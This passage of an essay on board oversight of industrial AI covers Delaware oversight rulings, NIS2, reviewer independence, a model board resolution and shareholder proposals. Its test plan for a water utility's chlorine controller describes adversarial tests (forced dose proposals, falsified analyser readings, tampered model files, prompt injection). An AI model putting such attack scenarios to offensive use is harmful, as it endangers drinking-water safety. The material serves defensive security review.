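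The directors argued that Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections. The court replied that these showed what management did, not that the board had a system for learning about it. The legal news service JD Supra explains in its summary of the ruling that letting management choose which safety problems to report is also not enough.

Blue Bell's outside laboratory repeatedly found the bacteria, but its results never reached the board. An independent review of an AI application could fail in the same way if the project manager summarises it for the directors. Strine notes that shareholders usually lose lawsuits over board oversight if the board had a relevant committee, regular reports on the risk, or outside monitors and auditors.

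The Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) describes it as the first trial of such oversight claims. The hearings ended in late March, and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a ruling for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

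Cybersecurity claims have fared worse than food safety claims. *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2022) describes a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach up to 18,000 customers. The board allegedly hadn't discussed cybersecurity once in the two years before the attack. The court called the reporting system "subpar" but dismissed the case because two committees were responsible for cybersecurity and nothing suggested bad faith. It also noted that no Delaware court had yet found directors potentially liable for failing to monitor a business risk rather than a breach of law.

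The same distinction applies to industrial AI. An attacker who distorts a factory's electricity price forecast costs the company money, which is a business risk. But if an attacker makes a water utility's chlorine controller let undisinfected water through, the utility may break drinking water law, and a claim against the utility's directors would look more like the one against Blue Bell's directors.

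The most recent major ruling favours directors. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders sued, and on 13 August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) reports that the board had a safety committee and received many reports on manufacturing risks. According to Yim, Cohen and colleagues in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, ignoring a warning now counts as bad faith only if the directors saw it, it clearly called for action, and it concerned misconduct similar to what later caused the damage. Routine reports of continuing problems don't meet this standard.

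Other recent decisions were stricter. Bonadurer, in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, reports that most claims over a drug maker's compliance with federal rules survived a motion to dismiss in September 2025. Bloomberg Law lists settlements of $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora and $190 million at Meta. But Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, report that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026.

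Delaware law requires directors to try to stay informed about the risks that matter most. It therefore doesn't require a board to order an independent review of AI, but a review that reports directly to the directors is good evidence that they tried to stay informed.

European law is more specific about cybersecurity. Article 20 of the European Union's *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires the management bodies of companies covered by NIS2 to approve security measures, oversee how the company carries them out, and take training. Member states must also make it possible to hold these bodies liable for infringements, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as personal accountability. Because NIS2 is a directive, the details depend on each country's legislation, and a company with separate management and supervisory boards should check which one the national law means. Directors who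 must oversee a security measure also need a way to find out whether it works.

The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to describing such a review. It tells directors to "gain assurance" on subjects including critical technology, suppliers and recovery plans, and its glossary says this often means audits, reviews or validation by third parties. It also recommends formal reports to the board at least quarterly. The code is guidance, so a board may choose another approach. The SolarWinds court refused to treat a stock exchange's non-binding cybersecurity guide as law, and it would probably take the same view of this code.

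### Inventory and triggers

The board can't decide what needs a review until it knows which AI the company uses. Management should list every application that informs or changes an industrial process, with its owner, supplier, model version, authority level, data sources, permissions and fallback. The list should include AI features that suppliers add to existing products through updates. Internal auditors can check the list against purchase records and the accounts that can write to the control network. If they find an unlisted application, it should lose its write access until someone has assessed it.

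The authority level and the worst plausible harm then determine who reviews the application. The table is one possible rule.

| Authority level | Money or product quality | Long outage or serious breach of law | Injury or public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Internal check | Internal check | Independent review |
| Acts after human approval | Internal check | Independent review | Independent review |
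| Controls directly | Internal check | Independent review | Independent review |

An AI application that gives advice needs independent review if the advice could lead to injury, because a tired operator may follow it, as in the invented case of the grid company's assistant. A maintenance model that only ranks worn bearings would normally need just an internal check.

A safety engineer from outside the project should estimate the possible harm, because project managers have a reason to describe it as small. The estimate should assume that an attacker controls the application and everything the application can change. In the chlorine example, an attacker could do harm even within the PLC's bounds, though the supplier might argue otherwise. At the lower bound of 1.0 mg/L, only 0.2 mg/L would remain when the water leaves the works, and the most distant customers would get about 0.1 mg/L, half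 the utility's minimum. The analyser should trigger the fallback before then, but an attacker might falsify its readings too. The controller therefore belongs in the bottom right cell of the table.

### Choosing and paying the reviewer

A committee of directors who don't run the business should choose the reviewer and pay it a fixed fee from the committee's own budget, whatever the verdict. The main evidence for this is the Gujarat experiment, which also assigned auditors at random and rechecked their work. A company could pick its reviewer at random from a list of qualified firms. If it commissions only two or three reviews a year, a second tester should repeat a few tests from every review, because rechecking one review in five would mean only about one recheck every two years.

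The reviewer should disclose any recent income from the supplier and should not get the contract to fix any faults it finds. Otherwise, it could earn more by exaggerating faults, which is also a bias even if it seems cautious.

| | Internal audit | Outside security firm | Certification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the plant | Usually good | Little at first | Often sees only the product |
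| Skill in attacking models | Often limited | Varies, so ask for earlier work | Depends on the standard |
| Who usually pays | The company, as salary | Whoever hires the firm | The supplier |
| Likely pressure | Careers inside the company | Hope of further contracts | The supplier can go elsewhere |
| Best use | Inventory, repairs and exceptions | Attacks on the installed application | Fixed requirements for products and development |

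Internal auditors can count as independent if they had no part in the project, report to the board and receive no bonus that depends on its launch. But they may not know how to create consistent false sensor readings. A certificate can save the reviewer from repeating checks on the supplier's development process.

For the chlorine controller, the best choice is probably an outside firm working with a treatment engineer from another utility, because security testers alone may not realise that a slightly low dose is more dangerous than a slightly high one. Internal audit could then confirm the repairs, which takes less specialised skill than finding the faults.

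### Access, tests and written findings

Reviewers need the application as the company will run it, with its real permissions, settings and network connections. They also need a test copy, logs, the supplier's technical documents and time with the operators. The purchase contract should guarantee this access. If the supplier still refuses, the reviewer should record what remained untested, and the committee should treat a large gap in testing as a reason not to release the application.

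The committee should fix the minimum tests and the required results before the review starts, so that nobody can lower the standard to fit the outcome. For the chlorine controller, they could be:

| What the reviewer does | Result required for release |
|---|---|
| Makes the model propose 6.0 mg/L | The dose stays at or below 2.5 mg/L, and conventional control takes over within an hour |
| Logs in as the application and tries to change the bounds or silence an alarm | Every attempt fails |
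| Makes the chlorine analyser read 0.4 mg/L too high | An alarm sounds, and an operator tests a water sample by hand |
| Keeps the dose slightly too low | Sensors in the pipe network reveal it before distant customers' water falls below the minimum |
| Supplies a model file with one altered number | The software refuses to load it |
| Switches off the AI without warning the shift | Chlorine stays within its limits for a full day |

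The reviewer can run the first five tests on the test copy, a simulator, or a treatment line that sends its water to waste during a planned shutdown, but nobody should run them on water that people will drink. The last test must involve the working plant and its real operators, with a supervisor ready to step in. An application that reads text also needs prompt injection tests in which the attackers may change their wording after each failed attempt.

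The written report should explain how the reviewer triggered each fault, what access an attacker would need, how bad the effect could be and how to fix the fault. It should also record how long the reviewer tried each attack that failed. The reviewer sends the report to the committee and to management on the same day. Management may attach a reply but may not edit the report.

The committee should record what it decided and why. After the Boeing ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, maintain a process for escalating and repairing problems, and document at the time how the board dealt with them. Nelles, Traps and colleagues give similar advice in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. Their firm represented Boeing, but lawyers who don't appear to have been involved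 read the ruling the same way on this point.

### Stopping, exceptions and repeat reviews

The power to stop deployment works best if the application stays off by default. At the waterworks, the person who manages the control network would not let the controller's account write to the PLC until the committee had approved the controller's release in writing. An impatient project manager would then have to ask a colleague to break a clear rule, which is harder than ignoring a board policy that depends on people reading a memo.

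Some applications will need to start before every repair is complete. The committee could grant an exception of up to 90 days, name one person responsible for the repair and lower the application's authority level in the meantime. For example, the chlorine controller might propose doses while operators decide whether to use them. When the exception expires, the account would lose its permission unless the committee has released the application.

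An exception should never allow the company to keep breaking the law. Yim and colleagues describe a 2025 case about Regions Bank in which directors knew of unlawful practices but took a year and a half to end them. The court found that this delay could support an inference of bad faith, because the board appeared to have put revenue ahead of compliance.

A release should cover only the version and permissions that the reviewer tested. A new base model, write access to another set point or wider dose limits would require another independent review, at least of everything the change could affect. If the waterworks routinely retrains its controller every month, a full review each time would be excessive. The committee can instead approve a fixed set of tests for engineers to run after each retraining, and have an outsider repeat them once a year. Engineers should install an urgent security patch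 first and retest within a few weeks.

### A model resolution

A board could adopt the following text and put the trigger table and the minimum tests in an annex:

1. Management shall keep an inventory of all AI applications that inform or change an industrial process. Internal audit shall check it every year.
2. No application that requires independent review may start work or receive permission to write to a control system until the safety committee releases it in writing.
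3. The committee shall choose the reviewer and pay a fixed fee that does not depend on the verdict. The reviewer must not have built, sold or sponsored the application and may not carry out the repairs.
4. Management shall give the reviewer access to the installed application, a test copy, the logs, the supplier's documents and the operators.
5. The reviewer shall perform at least the tests in the annex and send written findings to the committee and management at the same time.
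6. The committee shall not release an application that has an unrepaired serious flaw. It may grant one exception of up to 90 days, with a named person responsible and a lower authority level. No exception may permit a breach of law.
7. A release ends when the model, its permissions, its data sources or the limits on its actions change, unless the committee has approved a test plan for that kind of change.
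8. Operators may switch off any AI application at any time without prior approval.
9. Management shall report open findings, exceptions and overdue reviews to the board every quarter.
10. Applications already in use shall complete this procedure within 12 months, starting with those that control equipment directly.

The annex needs to define "serious flaw", or arguments about the term will delay every release. One option is to define it as any flaw that would let an attacker cause the kind of harm that triggered the review.

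### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost if

$$p \times c \times L > F + D$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the application has a serious flaw, $c$ is the share of such flaws that the review catches and the company repairs, $L$ is the expected loss from a flaw that remains, $F$ is the fee and $D$ is the cost of delay.

The most likely mistake is to use the cost of a disaster for $L$. Most flaws never lead to one, so $L$ has to include the chance that someone exploits the flaw. Suppose a serious chlorine incident would cost $20 million, and a remaining flaw has a 5% chance of causing one during the controller's life. Then $L$ is $1 million. If $p$ is 20% and $c$ is 50%, the review is worth

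$$0.20 \times 0.50 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

A $60,000 fee and six weeks' delay at $5,000 a week bring the cost to $90,000, slightly less than the benefit. These numbers are illustrative, and small changes can reverse the result. For example, if the company repairs only 60% of the flaws the reviewer finds, $c$ falls to 30% and the benefit falls to $60,000, which is less than the cost.

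The 5% chance of an incident is the least certain number, because there are no public cases from which to estimate it. A board can instead calculate the chance at which the review breaks even, which is 4.5% in this example. The directors then only have to judge whether the true chance is above or below 4.5%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

Delay is the easiest cost to reduce. If the waterworks starts with a trial period in which operators approve each dose, as ENEOS did with its valve settings, the reviewer can work during the trial and may cause no delay. The break-even chance would then fall to 3%.

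For a maintenance model whose worst mistake costs $300,000, the same percentages give a benefit of only $1,500. Any competent outside review would cost more than that, which supports limiting the requirement to applications that could do serious harm.

The formula also leaves out harm that the company doesn't pay for. A utility may lose much less than the customers who fall ill, so a board should include harm to others in $L$. Some directors will reasonably refuse to put a price on deaths and require a review for any application that could cause them.

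### Objections to compulsory review

Compulsory review could delay AI that protects the plant. An anomaly detector might wait two months for a reviewer while intruders are already inside the network. The delay is hard to justify for a detector that only raises alarms and receives its data through a one-way link, since the plant would have one fewer source of warning in the meantime. The board can let such tools start after an internal check. It should still require independent review for a detector that can disconnect controllers by itself, because an attacker could use false readings to make it stop the plant.

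Experts are scarce too, but the procedure can use them sparingly. If a company has 40 AI applications and only five need an independent review of 20 working days each, it needs 100 days of specialist work, less than half of one person's year. Several small waterworks that buy the same controller could share one review of the product and pay separately for a shorter check of each site. A utility that still can't find a qualified reviewer should run the application at a lower authority level. It would then lose some of the savings, which may be the policy's most serious drawback for a small utility.

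A more fundamental problem is that a review can give false assurance. Directors who hear that it "went well" may stop asking questions, as may have happened at Blue Bell. Reviewers can make this less likely by listing the attacks they did not test and giving no overall grade, but busy directors may still remember only that the application passed. The committee could reduce the risk by meeting the reviewer without management and asking how the reviewer would attack the plant with another month to prepare.

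Written findings might help an attacker who steals them or a shareholder who sues. The company can manage the first risk by storing the technical details separately from the systems they describe and giving most directors a shorter version. The legal concern also has some basis, since the plaintiffs in the Boeing case used the board's regular reports to write 95 pages of allegations. But the judge refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. A specific finding that directors read and ignored is a greater legal risk. Avoiding written findings would remove that evidence, but it would also leave the board as uninformed as Blue Bell's was.

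Some directors will object that this is management's job. They are right about the technical work, which the procedure leaves to engineers and reviewers. Few directors can judge an anomaly detector, and the UK code is not meant for people who manage cybersecurity from day to day. According to DSIT, the UK's technology department, boards already engage less than they might because they lack knowledge, training and time. A committee that is discussing alarm thresholds has taken on too much. The directors' job is to set the rule, choose who does the checking and decide whether to accept a serious flaw that someone has explained to them in plain language.

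### How shareholder proposals on AI have fared

Shareholders can ask a reluctant board to act on AI risks. The conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway owns energy companies, a railway and chemical businesses, so a board policy on AI would affect a great deal of industrial equipment. For its May 2025 annual meeting, the activist investor Tulipshare proposed a committee of independent directors to oversee AI risks across the group. The proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Charter committee to address risks of AI development and deployment*, would have let the committee hire independent experts. It received 3.56% of the votes.

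Reuters' *Berkshire shareholder calls for AI oversight panel* reports that Buffett controls 30.2% of the voting power, which is part of the explanation. But assuming every share was voted and Buffett cast all his votes against, support among the other shareholders was still only about 5%. The board's reason, according to Value Research's *Omaha Live*, was that the subsidiaries already manage operational risks, including those from AI. That is a fair argument for leaving reviews to the subsidiaries, but it doesn't explain how the parent board would learn that one of them had skipped a review.

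The focus on AI may not have affected the vote much. A proposal to have a Berkshire board committee review railway staffing and its effect on safety received 3.57% of the vote, according to PRI's *Railroad Safety Committee*. In May 2026, shareholders also overwhelmingly rejected a proposal for a report on how Berkshire oversees its workforce (Stempel, 2026, *Berkshire shareholders reject report on workforce oversight, approve say-on-pay*).

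Proposals at other companies did much better, especially when they asked for information instead of a new committee. Makinde and Lee, in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, count about 55 AI proposals in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. Requests for a report on the use of AI received 43.3% support at Netflix and 37.5% at Apple. The union federation AFL-CIO withdrew similar proposals at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements, so a proposal can succeed without a vote. Makinde and Lee work for an organisation that files such proposals, and some of their figures exclude insiders' votes. For example, they report that a proposal on targeted advertising at Alphabet received 37.7% of the independent vote, but only 14.3% of all votes.

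None of these proposals was about the security of AI in industrial plants. Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists topics from child safety and misinformation to water use and weapons, but not attacks on industrial AI. Rinkerman's *AI Proxy Wars* discusses three campaigns that included some security issues. Rinkerman is sceptical of such campaigns and warns that their ethical language can serve the sponsor's own political or economic goals.

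An investor who wants independent review of industrial AI would probably do best to start with a modest request, asking the company to disclose how many of its AI applications directly control equipment, how many of those an outsider has tested, and whether the board received the results. The company could disclose this without revealing any weaknesses.
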